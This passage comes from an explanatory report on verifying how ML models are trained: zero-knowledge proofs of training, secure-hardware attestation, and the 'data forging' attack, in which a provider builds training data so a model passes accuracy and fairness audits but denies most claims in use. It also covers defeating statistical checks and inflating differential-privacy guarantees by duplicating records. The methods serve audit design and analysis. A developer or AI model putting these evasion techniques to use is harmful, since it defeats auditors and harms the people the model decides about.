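- g = (p − y)x
- w′ = w − 0.1g

The auditor also checks that x and y belong to the committed dataset and that the proof of the next step starts from the commitment to w′.

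The proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider has to express every weight as a multiple of some small unit. If the unit is too coarse, updates round to zero and training stalls. For example, a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.04 give an update of 0.0004, which rounds to zero if the unit is 0.001. A finer unit solves this but makes proving slower.

Early systems could handle only simple models. Garg and colleagues proved the training of logistic regression in 2023. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented ZkAudit, which covers image classifiers and simple recommender systems, in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The provider commits to each training example, draws the training order from a public source of random bits, and proves the updates batch by batch. It then publishes the proofs, which anyone can check, and a commitment to the final weights.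 Accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training on three image datasets. At the finest precision, proving took 328 seconds per image, so a single pass over one of these datasets, 1,020 photographs of flowers, would take 93 hours on one machine. The researchers estimated that a provider willing to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy could prove a complete training run for as little as $282.

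*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive training steps into one. The size of this proof and the time needed to check it do not grow with the number of steps, but the time needed to produce it does. Proving one step takes 15 minutes for an image network with less than a tenth of GPT-2's parameters. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the number in the GPT-2 experiment, would take about six months.

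For an insurer, the system by Melissaris and colleagues may be more relevant. It proves the training of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and works well on tables of customer records. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving every step by showing that the final model is close to the best possible fit to the committed data. This suits models such as logistic regression, which normally have a single best fit, so the starting weights and the order of the examples hardly matter. But a neural network has many local optima, so a model's closeness to one reveals little about how the provider trained it.

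Proving the training of language models became feasible through *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves single LoRA training steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) starts from a public model and combines the steps into one proof of the whole run, including how the provider sampled the batches. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, ran VeriLoRA themselves on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the table gives their timings for inputs of 64 to 2,048 tokens. The other rows give the designers' own figures from various machines, so they indicate orders of magnitude but can't be used to rank the systems.

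| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Recommender | 3–24 s per example | 4.6 kB | 6 ms |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, images | 48–328 s per image | 9 kB | 10 ms |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, images, 10 million parameters | 15 min per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language model, 7 billion | 38–253 s per step | not reported | 12–40 s |
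| *VeriLoRA* | Language model, 13 billion | 45–327 s per step | not reported | 13–47 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, size not reported | 17–31 s per step | not reported | under 0.2 s |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues found that proving a training step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it. At the longest input length, a thousand steps take about 23 seconds to run and almost three days to prove.

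Most of the overhead comes from three things. First, AI chips multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers very quickly, but many proof systems need 256-bit numbers, which the chips have to handle in pieces. Second, the proof has to cover every intermediate value in the calculation. For one step of the 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on a single processor only because it works through one layer at a time. Third, the prover has to commit to all those values. The frozen weights add about 11.5 seconds per step regardless of the input length.

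Checking a proof usually takes little computation, but it can take more than the training itself. Xia and colleagues' figures imply that verifying one VeriLoRA step at the longest input takes about 1,700 times as long as running the step. An auditor who could see the weights and data could check the step much faster by running it again. In this case, the proof keeps the weights and data secret but doesn't save any work.

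Another limitation is that these systems prove training in whole-number arithmetic, while AI developers train in floating point. Peigné and colleagues consider this mismatch acceptable for proofs of inference but not for proofs of training, which aim to show which operations the hardware performed. A provider can avoid the mismatch by training in whole-number arithmetic, as ZkAudit does, and deploying the resulting model. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) works on the theory of another solution, proofs for calculations that are only approximately correct.

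### Signatures from secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that protects the program inside it from the machine's owner. Allen and colleagues note that it can hide a computation and also certify it. In outline, the chip hashes the training program before running it. When training ends, the chip signs the hashes of the program, the data and the final weights with a key the manufacturer installed. The auditor checks the signature and confirms that the program's hash matches the code both sides agreed on, without rerunning any of the training.

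Using secure hardware is much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the chip. The auditor also has to assume that a provider that houses the machine cannot extract the chip's key. Some systems limit the work that the secure hardware does. Xia and colleagues describe one for fine-tuning in which the provider commits to intermediate results as it trains, and the secure hardware later recomputes a random sample of them. This added an overhead of 11% to 36% to training. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the provider had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples.

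Peigné and colleagues doubt that governments could base an international agreement on such chips, because a handful of companies own the designs. They also estimate that developing and installing hardware made for verification would take six to ten years.

### The distance to a frontier model

Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 chips. The largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many, and the proofs for it cover single fine-tuning steps in which most of the weights stay frozen. Transcripts have been tested somewhat closer to Llama's scale. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead for their 2-billion-parameter model over 100 million tokens of training. That is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, or one thirty-millionth of the Llama run.

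Scaling up the existing zero-knowledge methods won't close this gap. Peigné and colleagues cite an estimate that these methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

Their own proposal relies on sampling. During training, the provider publishes hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. After the hashes are published, the auditor picks a step and some random entries from its calculations. The provider re-runs the step on ordinary chips and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the declared floating-point operations. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random picks miss all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The auditor also taps the network between the machines, because a provider could otherwise publish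 consistent hashes for a run that never happened.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, not counting the proofs, and that a proof of concept would take about three years. Nobody has built the system, and Peigné and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The one they consider riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the method that computes the gradients) for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with Kaizen, whose proofs include backpropagation for 10 million parameters. The claim may be true for floating-point arithmetic, which the design by Peigné and colleagues requires.

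The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also proposes combining network taps with random samples from records that the developer has committed to. But MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running the samples in facilities with no outside connection, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs only if they mature enough to be the better choice.

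### What an accepted proof rules out

Suppose an insurer has to prove every step of its training. If it edits the weights by hand after the last step, the released model no longer matches the final commitment. If it adds an undeclared step, the next proof starts from weights that no earlier proof covers. If it swaps a batch, the new examples do not match the commitment to the data. A complete zero-knowledge proof rules out each of these manipulations, even if the insurer tries it only once. With a transcript, an auditor can reliably detect the manipulation only by re-running the segment where it occurred. A proof of a single fine-tuning step gives no assurance about the other steps.

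The insurer still makes many decisions. It usually chooses the model's architecture and learning rate, and these proofs don't stop it from training many models and submitting the one it likes best. Control over the randomness varies. ZkAudit takes the training order from public random bits, while Choi and colleagues let the provider choose r. A provider that supplies all its own random numbers can use them to plant a backdoor, as a later section explains.

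The insurer still supplies the data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated examples. The insurer can invent thousands of past claims that follow a rule against large payouts, commit to them, and train on them exactly as it declared.

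## Training data forged so that honest training passes the audit

An accuracy audit may still catch an insurer that trains its model on invented claims, because a model that denies nearly everyone gets many claims wrong. But if the insurer knows which claims the auditor will use, it can invent training data from which a model learns to decide those claims correctly and deny almost all others. A model honestly trained on that data passes both the accuracy audit and the proof of training.

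Luck and colleagues published this attack at USENIX Security in 2026 and call it data forging. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* had already warned that if an auditor checks only the training, a provider can construct an "easy" dataset on which its model looks fair. Luck and colleagues worked out how to forge data against the auditor's own test set, proved that the method works for decision trees, and measured its effect.

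### The attack as a game

Cryptographers often define an attack as a game with exact conditions for winning. In this one, the auditor moves first:

1. The auditor draws an audit set S at random from the population.
2. The provider studies S, then produces a training dataset D and a model h.
3. The auditor checks h on S, and may also check that h = Train(D, r).

The provider wins if the model passes these checks, lacks the required property on the population, and serves the provider's own goal. For the insurer, this means that h is wrong on at most 5% of the claims in S, is wrong on more than 5% of claims in the population, and denies more than 90% of claims in the population.

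The game assumes the checks work perfectly, so the provider cannot win by breaking a commitment or faking a proof. The provider also does not win if its model could pass without deception. For example, if 96% of all claims were invalid, a model that denied every claim would be 96% accurate and should pass.

### One audit claim and four forged neighbours

The main version of the attack uses a *decision tree*, a model that applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is below $4,500. Each path through the tests ends in a *leaf*, which gives the model's answer. The standard training method, CART, repeatedly picks the test that best separates the training examples by label. It can continue until every leaf is *pure*, meaning that all its training examples have the same label.

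Suppose the model uses two features of a claim, the amount in thousands of dollars and the number of years the customer has held the policy. The audit set contains a single valid claim, (5, 3). The insurer puts this claim in its training data with the correct label, "approve". It then picks a small distance ε, here 1, and adds four invented claims labeled "deny", each differing from the audit claim by ε in one feature: (4, 3), (6, 3), (5, 2) and (5, 4).

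CART can separate these five records only by cutting off the invented claims one at a time. If it places each cut halfway between neighbouring values, as is usual, the finished tree contains these rules:

1. If the amount is below 4.5, deny.
2. If the amount is above 5.5, deny.
3. If the policy is less than 2.5 years old, deny.
4. If the policy is more than 3.5 years old, deny.
5. Otherwise, approve.

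The tree approves the audit claim and denies everything outside a small square around it, whatever the order of the cuts.

The attack works because each question tests a single feature, so every leaf covers a box with sides parallel to the axes. If another claim, for $9,000 from a customer of eight years, shared a leaf with the audit claim, the box would contain every point between (5, 3) and (9, 8), including the invented claim (6, 3). That claim is labelled "deny", so the leaf would not be pure and training would have to continue. The same argument applies in every direction, so the insurer needs only two neighbours per feature and none at the corners.

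Luck and colleagues prove the general result. If the tree grows until its leaves are pure, it approves a claim x only if some audit claim r satisfies

|xᵢ − rᵢ| < ε for every feature i.

The tree also answers every audit claim correctly, because each one is in the training data with its true label. To forge the data, the insurer needs only n(2d + 1) records for n audit claims with d features each, or 41,000 records for 1,000 claims with 20 features.

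The insurer has to choose ε carefully, because if it is too large, the boxes will cover many ordinary claims and the tree will approve those too. If all the features are whole numbers, ε = 1 works well, because the invented records look like possible claims and the tree approves only exact matches of valid audit claims. But a neighbour of one audit claim may then be identical to another audit claim with the opposite label. No tree can give identical claims different answers, so the insurer would need a smaller ε.

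If 60% of claims are valid and the tree denies nearly all claims, it is about 40% accurate on the population but 100% accurate on the audit set. The insurer wins the game, and its decisions still pass proofs of inference.

### Results on six datasets

To test the attack, Luck and colleagues used six public datasets that are common in fairness research: ACSEmployment, Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit, and Communities and Crime. In each run they held back 30% of the records as fresh data and took 1,000 others as the audit set, or 500 for German Credit, which is smaller. The remaining records formed the initial training set. They averaged the results over ten runs.

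A parameter p sets the strength of the attack. At p = 0 the provider trains honestly. At p = 1 it surrounds every audit record with neighbours that have the opposite label and inverts every label in the ordinary training data. For values in between, it applies both changes to a share p of the records. Luck and colleagues added extra copies of the audit set to defeat simple statistical comparisons, which the next section covers.

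In the accuracy experiments, which aimed to make the model wrong as often as possible, the attack produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit set and under 30% on fresh samples. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. A tree can do worse than that because it has learned real patterns from inverted labels, so it tends to be wrong where a tree trained on correct labels would be right.

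The insurer's actual goal is to deny claims, rather than simply to make its model inaccurate. Luck and colleagues tested this goal on ACSEmployment, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person has a job, and an unfavourable prediction stands in for a denied claim. As p approached 1, the denial rate on fresh records approached 100% and accuracy fell to roughly 60%, which is the accuracy of a model that denies everyone when about 60% of people should get an unfavourable answer. On the audit set, the denial rate stayed close to that of an honest model and accuracy rose towards 100%, so an auditor who checked both would have noticed nothing.

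The fairness attack uses the same boxes with different labels. The provider gives the audit records random labels, so both groups get favourable decisions at about the same rate. The provider labels the neighbours by group, with one group always approved and the other always denied. On three datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the trees had a demographic parity gap close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1, the maximum, in use.

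Random labels leave a small gap between the groups' approval rates by chance, typically around 0.03 with 500 people in each group. A provider facing a strict tolerance could remove the gap by approving exactly half of each group. Random labels would also fail an accuracy audit, but requiring both audits does not solve the problem, because the provider can choose any set of answers inside the boxes that passes both.

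### When the provider knows only part of the audit set

The attacks still work when the provider knows only a small fraction of the audit set. However, the experiments vary this fraction and the share of inverted training labels together, through a single parameter p, so the results do not show how much each contributes. Simple arithmetic can still put a limit on what a partial leak can achieve.

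Let k be the share of the audit set that the provider knows, and let a be the model's accuracy on the population. The model can answer all the known claims correctly. The unknown ones are as good as fresh data, so the model gets a share a of them right. To pass a 95% bar, it needs

k + (1 − k)a ≥ 0.95.

In a fairness audit, the provider can offset bias against the other people by approving every known person from the disadvantaged group and none from the favoured group. If the true gap is g and the provider knows the same share k of both groups, the auditor measures (1 − k)g − k. The table shows how bad a model can be and still pass, ignoring sampling error.

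| Share of audit set known | Lowest true accuracy that passes a 95% bar | Largest true gap that passes a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 94.4% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 93.3% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 90% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 |

A small leak therefore barely weakens a strict accuracy audit. The insurer that denies 90 of every 100 claims, and so is at most 50% accurate, would need to know at least 90% of the audit set to pass. Leaks weaken fairness audits much more. Knowing a tenth of the audit set lets a provider hide a gap more than three times the tolerance, and knowing half lets it hide any gap.

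### Whether a stricter training procedure would help

The theorem requires a tree grown until its leaves are pure, which is common practice. By default, scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps splitting until the leaves are pure or too small to split. In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue that these two methods for combining trees work well because they fit every training example. A fully grown tree fits an odd example so locally that nearby predictions hardly change. This protects the model from errors in the data, but in the insurer's forged data the odd examples are the valid audit claims.

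An auditor could still insist on a procedure that prevents such a close fit. One option is *pruning*, which removes branches that contribute too little. The method in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide looks for the tree T with the lowest

cost(T) = R(T) + α × (number of leaves),

where R(T) is traditionally the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong and α is the penalty for each leaf.

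In the example with one audit claim, the full tree has five leaves and makes no errors, so its penalized error is 5α. A tree with a single leaf that denies everything gets one record in five wrong, so its penalized error is 0.2 + α. Pruning therefore removes the box around the audit claim once α exceeds 0.05, and the insurer fails the audit. The insurer can raise this threshold to 0.125 by including the audit claim four times, because denying everything then gets half the records wrong. More copies would not help, because they would push the pruned tree towards approving everything.

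Pruning can weaken the attack if α is large enough, but a large α also removes useful detail from an honest tree. Developers usually choose α by testing on records they kept out of training, but here the insurer would supply those records too.

Another option is to require a minimum number of records in each leaf. According to scikit-learn's documentation, five is a good first value to try, although one is often best for classification with few classes. The insurer can get around a minimum of five by including every forged record five times. A minimum share would be harder to evade. If every leaf must hold at least 1% of the training data, the tree can have at most 100 leaves, too few to put a separate box around each of 600 valid audit claims. A cap on depth works similarly, since a tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves.

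Luck and colleagues report no tests with pruned trees. The nearest evidence comes from their experiments with XGBoost, the method whose training Melissaris and colleagues can prove in zero knowledge. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it, so the theorem about single trees does not apply. At first the attack failed because the 2d neighbours around each audit record outweighed it, and the model got the audit records wrong. Including each audit record 2d times in the training data fixed this. The modified attack evaded accuracy audits on all three datasets tested, over five runs each.

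A maximum depth of 10 and a standard penalty on large outputs restricted these models somewhat, but each model had 500 trees with up to 1,024 leaves per tree, which left plenty of room for boxes. An auditor who wants to limit this freedom has to restrict the whole model.

### Neural networks

The evidence is weaker for neural networks. A network does not divide its inputs into boxes, so a forged neighbour does not firmly separate an audit record from everything beyond it. Luck and colleagues used fairly shallow networks with very large layers, which memorise training examples more readily. They sampled a lot of training data and gave each record an honest or dishonest label depending on its distance from the nearest audit record.

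On ACSEmployment, the networks averaged 88.82% accuracy on the audit set and 69.83% on held-out data over ten runs. They would have missed the insurer's 95% threshold. But honest models also make many errors when predicting employment, so an auditor would have to set a lower threshold for this task, and the forged networks could well meet it.

Earlier research on why networks generalise suggests that a stronger attack is possible. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 network to read house numbers in street photographs. Ordinary training gave 97.1% accuracy on new images. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The resulting network still classified every ordinary training image correctly, but only 28.2% of new ones. In a simpler two-dimensional task,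 they could see that many training points sat on small "islands" of the correct label surrounded by the wrong one, much like the boxes in a forged tree.

A proof of training would expose an objective that rewards wrong answers if the provider had declared an ordinary one. However, when a task has only two possible answers, rewarding the wrong answer is mathematically the same as training normally on the example with its label flipped. A provider could therefore get the same effect by changing the data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) added wrongly labelled examples to sets of 6,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs. The networks fitted the original sets but generalised poorly. They were not studying audits, but the original sets play the same part as an audit set that the provider knows.

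Both groups argue that ordinary training avoids such bad solutions because good ones occupy a far larger region of the space of possible weights. Huang and colleagues estimated the difference for the house-number data at 10,000 orders of magnitude or more. This gives an auditor little assurance, because it applies to training on correctly labelled data. Once the data contain enough wrong labels, the good solutions no longer fit them, and training has to reach a different solution.

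Common training techniques might make the attack harder. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) shows that a network started from deliberately bad weights can learn its training set perfectly and still lose up to 40% in test accuracy. Combining data augmentation (adding slightly altered copies of each example with the same label), momentum (carrying part of each update over to the next) and a penalty on large weights eliminated this drop. However, those networks had correct training data to help them recover, and an insurer's forged dataset would not provide that. Data augmentation seems the most promising of the three, because altered copies of a valid audit claim would conflict with the invented denials of similar claims. Luck and colleagues report no test of this.

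There is no theorem for neural networks like the one for trees. Godinot and colleagues showed in 2024 that flexible models make audits easier to manipulate, but flexibility only ensures that a suitable network exists. A provider that has to prove its training also needs the declared procedure to find that network from the forged data. Luck and colleagues leave open how a network's capacity relates to the attack's success. Their largest networks had 226 million parameters and learned an artificial task with eight features. None of these experiments involved a language model, and Fan and colleagues say it is unknown whether the patterns they found extend to language modelling.

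### Why defences against data poisoning do not apply

Forging training data resembles *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. The victim of ordinary poisoning is a provider that wants an accurate model, and the attacker is an outsider who slips bad records into data the provider collects from its users or the internet. When the provider forges the data, it is the attacker, and the auditor needs protection. The provider can invent every record, and the auditor normally sees neither the data nor the model.

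Defences against poisoning usually assume that most of the data are sound. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) presents Antidote, a program that can prove that a limited number of poisoned examples would not change a decision tree's answer. For one image of a handwritten seven, it proved this for up to 192 poisoned examples, which covers about 10⁴³² possible training sets. An insurer that forges its entire dataset far exceeds such a limit.

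Another defence trains the decision tree with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) tests this defence against a hidden pattern in the corner of an image, meant to make a tree read zeros as ones. With 0.01% of the training data poisoned, the pattern worked almost every time on ordinary trees of depth 4. On the private trees, it worked less than 20% of the time on average, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Differential privacy lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.6% to 95.1% at the looser of two privacy settings, and to 77.7% at the stricter one.

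An auditor could require the declared procedure to add noise during training that hides the influence of any one record, and a proof of training would show that the insurer followed it. But the insurer can still repeat a forged record, and a thousand copies have a thousand times the influence of one.

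## Checking the training data itself

Forged data can pass a proof of training because the proof doesn't check whether the data is real. An obvious fix is to make the provider also prove something about the dataset. The insurer could keep its records secret but would have to show that they resemble real claims, or that someone else vouches for them.

### Comparing averages

The auditor does not know the true distribution of claims, so it has to compare the training data with a sample. The simplest sample is the audit set. Luck and colleagues cite two systems, one by Chang and colleagues and one by Duddu and colleagues, that use cryptography to check the distribution of data without revealing the records.

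Welch's t-test divides the difference between two samples' averages by √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂), the typical size of a chance difference, where v is a sample's variance and n is its size. If the result, t, falls outside roughly ±2, the usual conclusion is that the two samples come from populations with different averages.

The simplest forged data would fail some of these comparisons. Suppose claims have ten features and 60% of the audit claims are valid. Each audit claim then comes with 20 invented neighbours, all labelled "deny", so only about 3% of the training records are labelled "approve". The average amount among denied claims also shifts, because most denied claims are now neighbours of valid ones.

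The insurer can hide both differences by repeating the whole audit set in its training data. With k copies, the share of approvals is 0.6k/(k + 20), or 59.4% for k = 2,000. The attack still works on a fully grown decision tree, because the tree fits every record however often it appears.

Luck and colleagues prove that this works for many statistics at once. Let d be the number of features, and suppose that adding one record to a dataset of N records changes the statistic by at most c/N. For the average of a feature, c is the feature's range. Let γ be the small error that comes from sorting the records into bins. To bring the statistic on the training data within ε of its value on the audit set, it is enough to include

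k ≥ 2dc / (ε − 2γ)

copies of the audit set. With ten features, a range of 1, a tolerance of 0.01 and a negligible γ, this gives 2 × 10 × 1 / 0.01 = 2,000 copies. A tolerance of 0.01 is strict enough for the purpose. If the audit set has 1,000 claims and the feature's standard deviation is 0.3, Welch's test at the usual 5% level accepts differences of up to about 0.019. The insurer's dataset grows from 21,000 records to about two million, so the proof of training costs more, but the insurer does not have to invent anything new.

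Luck and colleagues measured the effect on ACSEmployment by comparing the training data with the audit set one feature at a time, separately for people with and without a job. They also used Levene's test, which compares variances instead of averages. A test statistic near zero means a close match. Two of the features, education and military status, are census codes.

| Feature and group | Average, honest data | Average, forged data | t, honest | t, forged | Levene, honest | Levene, forged |
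|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, no job | 41.67 | 41.97 | 0.65 | 0.003 | 0.62 | 0.003 |
| Age, job | 43.92 | 43.81 | 0.71 | 0.011 | 1.65 | 0.019 |
| Education, no job | 13.40 | 13.42 | 0.80 | 0.036 | 0.48 | 0.0003 |
| Education, job | 18.46 | 18.51 | 0.95 | 0.130 | 1.23 | 0.025 |
| Military status, no job | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 1.02 | 0.001 |
| Military status, job | 3.81 | 3.83 | 0.87 | 0.176 | 1.24 | 0.030 |

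At the 5% significance level, honest data should fail these tests about 5% of the time by chance, but the forged data never failed. An auditor who relied on the tests would flag more honest providers than dishonest ones.

### Checks that the theorem does not settle

The theorem covers any statistic that depends only on the share of records in each range of values and that no single record can change much. Averages and standard deviations qualify, including those within subgroups. Luck and colleagues consider this a broad class and doubt that other tests would do better, but they leave the question open. Two simple checks either fall outside the class or use its statistics differently. Luck and colleagues tested neither on forged data, so the arguments for and against them rest on reasoning alone.

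One check is to count duplicates. The theorem applies only to statistics that have the same value for a dataset and for 2,000 copies of it, and a duplicate count differs between the two. The provider could prove in zero knowledge that no record appears more than, say, five times, which would rule out 2,000 exact copies.

The insurer could respond by altering each copy slightly, for example by changing the amount by a few cents. If the altered claims still fall inside the tree's small box around the audit claim, the averages stay the same and the auditor can't detect the copies by counting duplicates. When all features are whole numbers, the box may hold only one possible claim, so any altered copy would fall outside it. But honest records in such data are often identical, because many people share the same age, education and military status, so the auditor would have to allow many duplicates.

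The auditor could look for dense clusters of similar records instead. The insurer might then pad its data with invented approved claims whose features are each ordinary but never occur together, such as a claim from a 22-year-old who has held a policy for 30 years. Tests that check one feature at a time would miss these records, and the insurer would lose no money by approving such claims, because no real customer files them.

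The other check treats a very close match as a warning. With honest data, t is typically around 0.8 in size and falls below 0.06 only about 5% of the time. In four of the six rows above, the average for forged data is below 0.06, so an auditor who flagged tiny values as well as large ones would probably have caught many of these datasets. Luck and colleagues concede that an auditor might find such a match suspicious, but reply that the provider can relax the match, at a higher risk of failing the audit. But a provider who knows the audit set can run the test itself and adjust the number of copies until t looks ordinary, so this check would mainly catch careless providers.

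The provider loses this control if the auditor compares the training data with claims the provider has never seen. Two million records copied from 1,000 audit claims contain little more information than those 1,000 claims, but Welch's formula treats them as two million independent records. The forged data would therefore fail a given test against 1,000 fresh claims about 17% of the time instead of 5%. A larger sample would raise that figure, but it would also flag honest insurers whose customers differ slightly from the general population. An auditor who has fresh claims can instead test the model on them directly.

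Statistical tests may be more useful when combined with limits on the training procedure, such as pruning. After 2,000 copies, the invented neighbours make up only 1% of the data, so a tree that ignored them would get just 1% of its training records wrong. It would also need far fewer leaves, since it would not have to put a separate box around every valid audit claim. Even light pruning would favour this simpler tree, which treats the audit claims like any others. Adding copies therefore helps the insurer pass the test but makes pruning more likely to remove the manipulation. Luck and colleagues report no experiment with this combination.

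### A certificate without an audit set

For some properties there is no audit set to compare with, and the proof of training is the whole certificate. The main example is differential privacy, whose random noise here serves to keep the model from revealing individual records. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, use the following definition. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ of the same size that differ in one record, and for any set E of possible resulting models,

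Pr[A(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in E] + δ.

ε measures the possible loss of privacy, so smaller is better, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and someone thinks the dataset is equally likely to contain Anna's claim or another claim in its place. No matter how closely they study the model, they can become at most 73% sure that Anna's claim was in the dataset.

A black-box audit cannot confirm a differential privacy guarantee. The auditor can attack the model and measure how much it leaks, but a better attack might reveal more, so the result is only a lower limit on ε. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an audit that measured an ε of 1.6 where the theoretical limit was 8, so the auditor could not tell whether the claimed value was right. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard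 cryptographic assumptions, a provider can set up a service that gives its training data to anyone with a secret key, and that no feasible black-box audit can distinguish this service from a private one.

Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore have the provider prove that it trained with the required noise:

1. The provider commits to its training data.
2. The provider commits to a random number, and the auditor then sends another. Together they form the seed for every random choice in the training. The provider cannot pick convenient noise, and the auditor never learns the seed.
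3. At each step, the provider computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C. It adds random noise in proportion to C before updating the weights.
4. The provider proves in zero knowledge that it followed these rules for the declared number of steps.

Certifying a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵ took about 100 hours. Certifying one with 80% accuracy at ε = 0.18 took only 4 hours. The proofs covered the training of a simple classifier on the outputs of a network already trained on public images, which reduced the computation needed.

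Later systems are faster or handle larger models. Like Tan and colleagues, Bell and colleagues test how close the result is to the best fit instead of checking every step, but they do so for a short series of problems. For a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier system. Their system is likewise limited to models such as logistic regression. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves each step separately and combines the results into one small proof. For a network with 11 million parameters, proving 20 batches took 86 minutes and checking the proof took 5 milliseconds.

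### Ten copies of one record

Luck and colleagues point out that a provider can undermine this certificate by copying records before it commits to the data. The provider can do this without any knowledge of an audit set. It follows the declared procedure exactly, and its proof is valid.

The definition protects one record at a time. Suppose the certified ε is 1 and Anna's claim appears ten times. Removing Anna from the dataset then means changing ten records. Each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e, or about 2.7, so all ten can multiply it by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Anna's ε is therefore limited only to 10, not 1. The person who was at most 73% sure that her claim was in the data could now be more than 99.99% sure. The allowance for failure also grows, from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.13.

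The protection weakens because the noise added in training is only large enough to hide one gradient of length C. Ten copies of Anna's claim yield ten gradients. The provider shortens each one separately, so together they can move the weights by up to ten times as much. This factor of 10 is an upper limit on the leak. Luck and colleagues give no experimental results for this attack, so it is unclear how much an attacker would learn in practice.

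A provider has a motive to do this because noise makes models less accurate. It could even copy every record ten times. A random batch of the same size would look almost the same as before, so training would hardly change. But each copy would be only a tenth as likely to enter a given batch as the original record was, and when batches are small relative to the dataset, the usual formulas would then give an ε roughly ten times lower. The provider could advertise much stronger privacy without protecting anyone better, or reduce the noise and keep the old certificate.

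The same problem can arise without dishonesty. A customer who filed ten claims appears in the insurer's data ten times, and an ε calculated per claim understates what the model may reveal about that customer. Luck and colleagues compare this with a known flaw in private database queries, where the standard guarantee fails if one user has several rows. An honest insurer would have to limit the number of claims per customer or state a higher ε.

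The newer proof systems do not solve this problem. Abdolmaleki and colleagues define privacy in terms of one individual's data but treat each individual as a single training example. They tie every training step to the same committed dataset, so the provider cannot change the data midway. However, a dataset that contained ten copies of one example from the start would still pass, and their list of possible attacks does not include this one.

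Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate covers only leaks from the data the provider committed to. They argue that a provider has less reason to manipulate its data when it cannot control the random seed. This may discourage a provider that hoped to tune the data to particular noise, but extra copies of a record weaken its protection whatever the seed is. They suggest adding a proof that the provider did not manipulate the data beforehand, for instance by spreading information across records. An insurer could write Anna's diagnosis into the notes on nine other customers, and a check for duplicates would not find it.

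### Having someone else vouch for the data

Luck and colleagues suggest that the people in the dataset could sign their own records, each with a separate cryptographic key. The provider would then prove in zero knowledge that every training record has a valid signature from a different person. Ten copies of one person's record would fail this check. Luck and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of forged data.

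Somebody also has to check that the keys belong to real people. If the insurer could issue keys, it could invent customers and sign for them. A government identity scheme could prevent this. Most existing records also have no signatures, and the insurer would have to contact past customers to get them.

Customer signatures do less to prevent the forged data that fool an accuracy audit. Customers can confirm what they claimed, but they can't judge neutrally whether the claim was valid. If the insurer still supplies the labels, it can mark thousands of genuine, signed claims "deny". To prevent this, a doctor or independent assessor would also have to sign the correct decision. With both signatures, the insurer could not invent neighbours for the audit claims or reverse the labels of real ones, but it could still choose which records to leave out.

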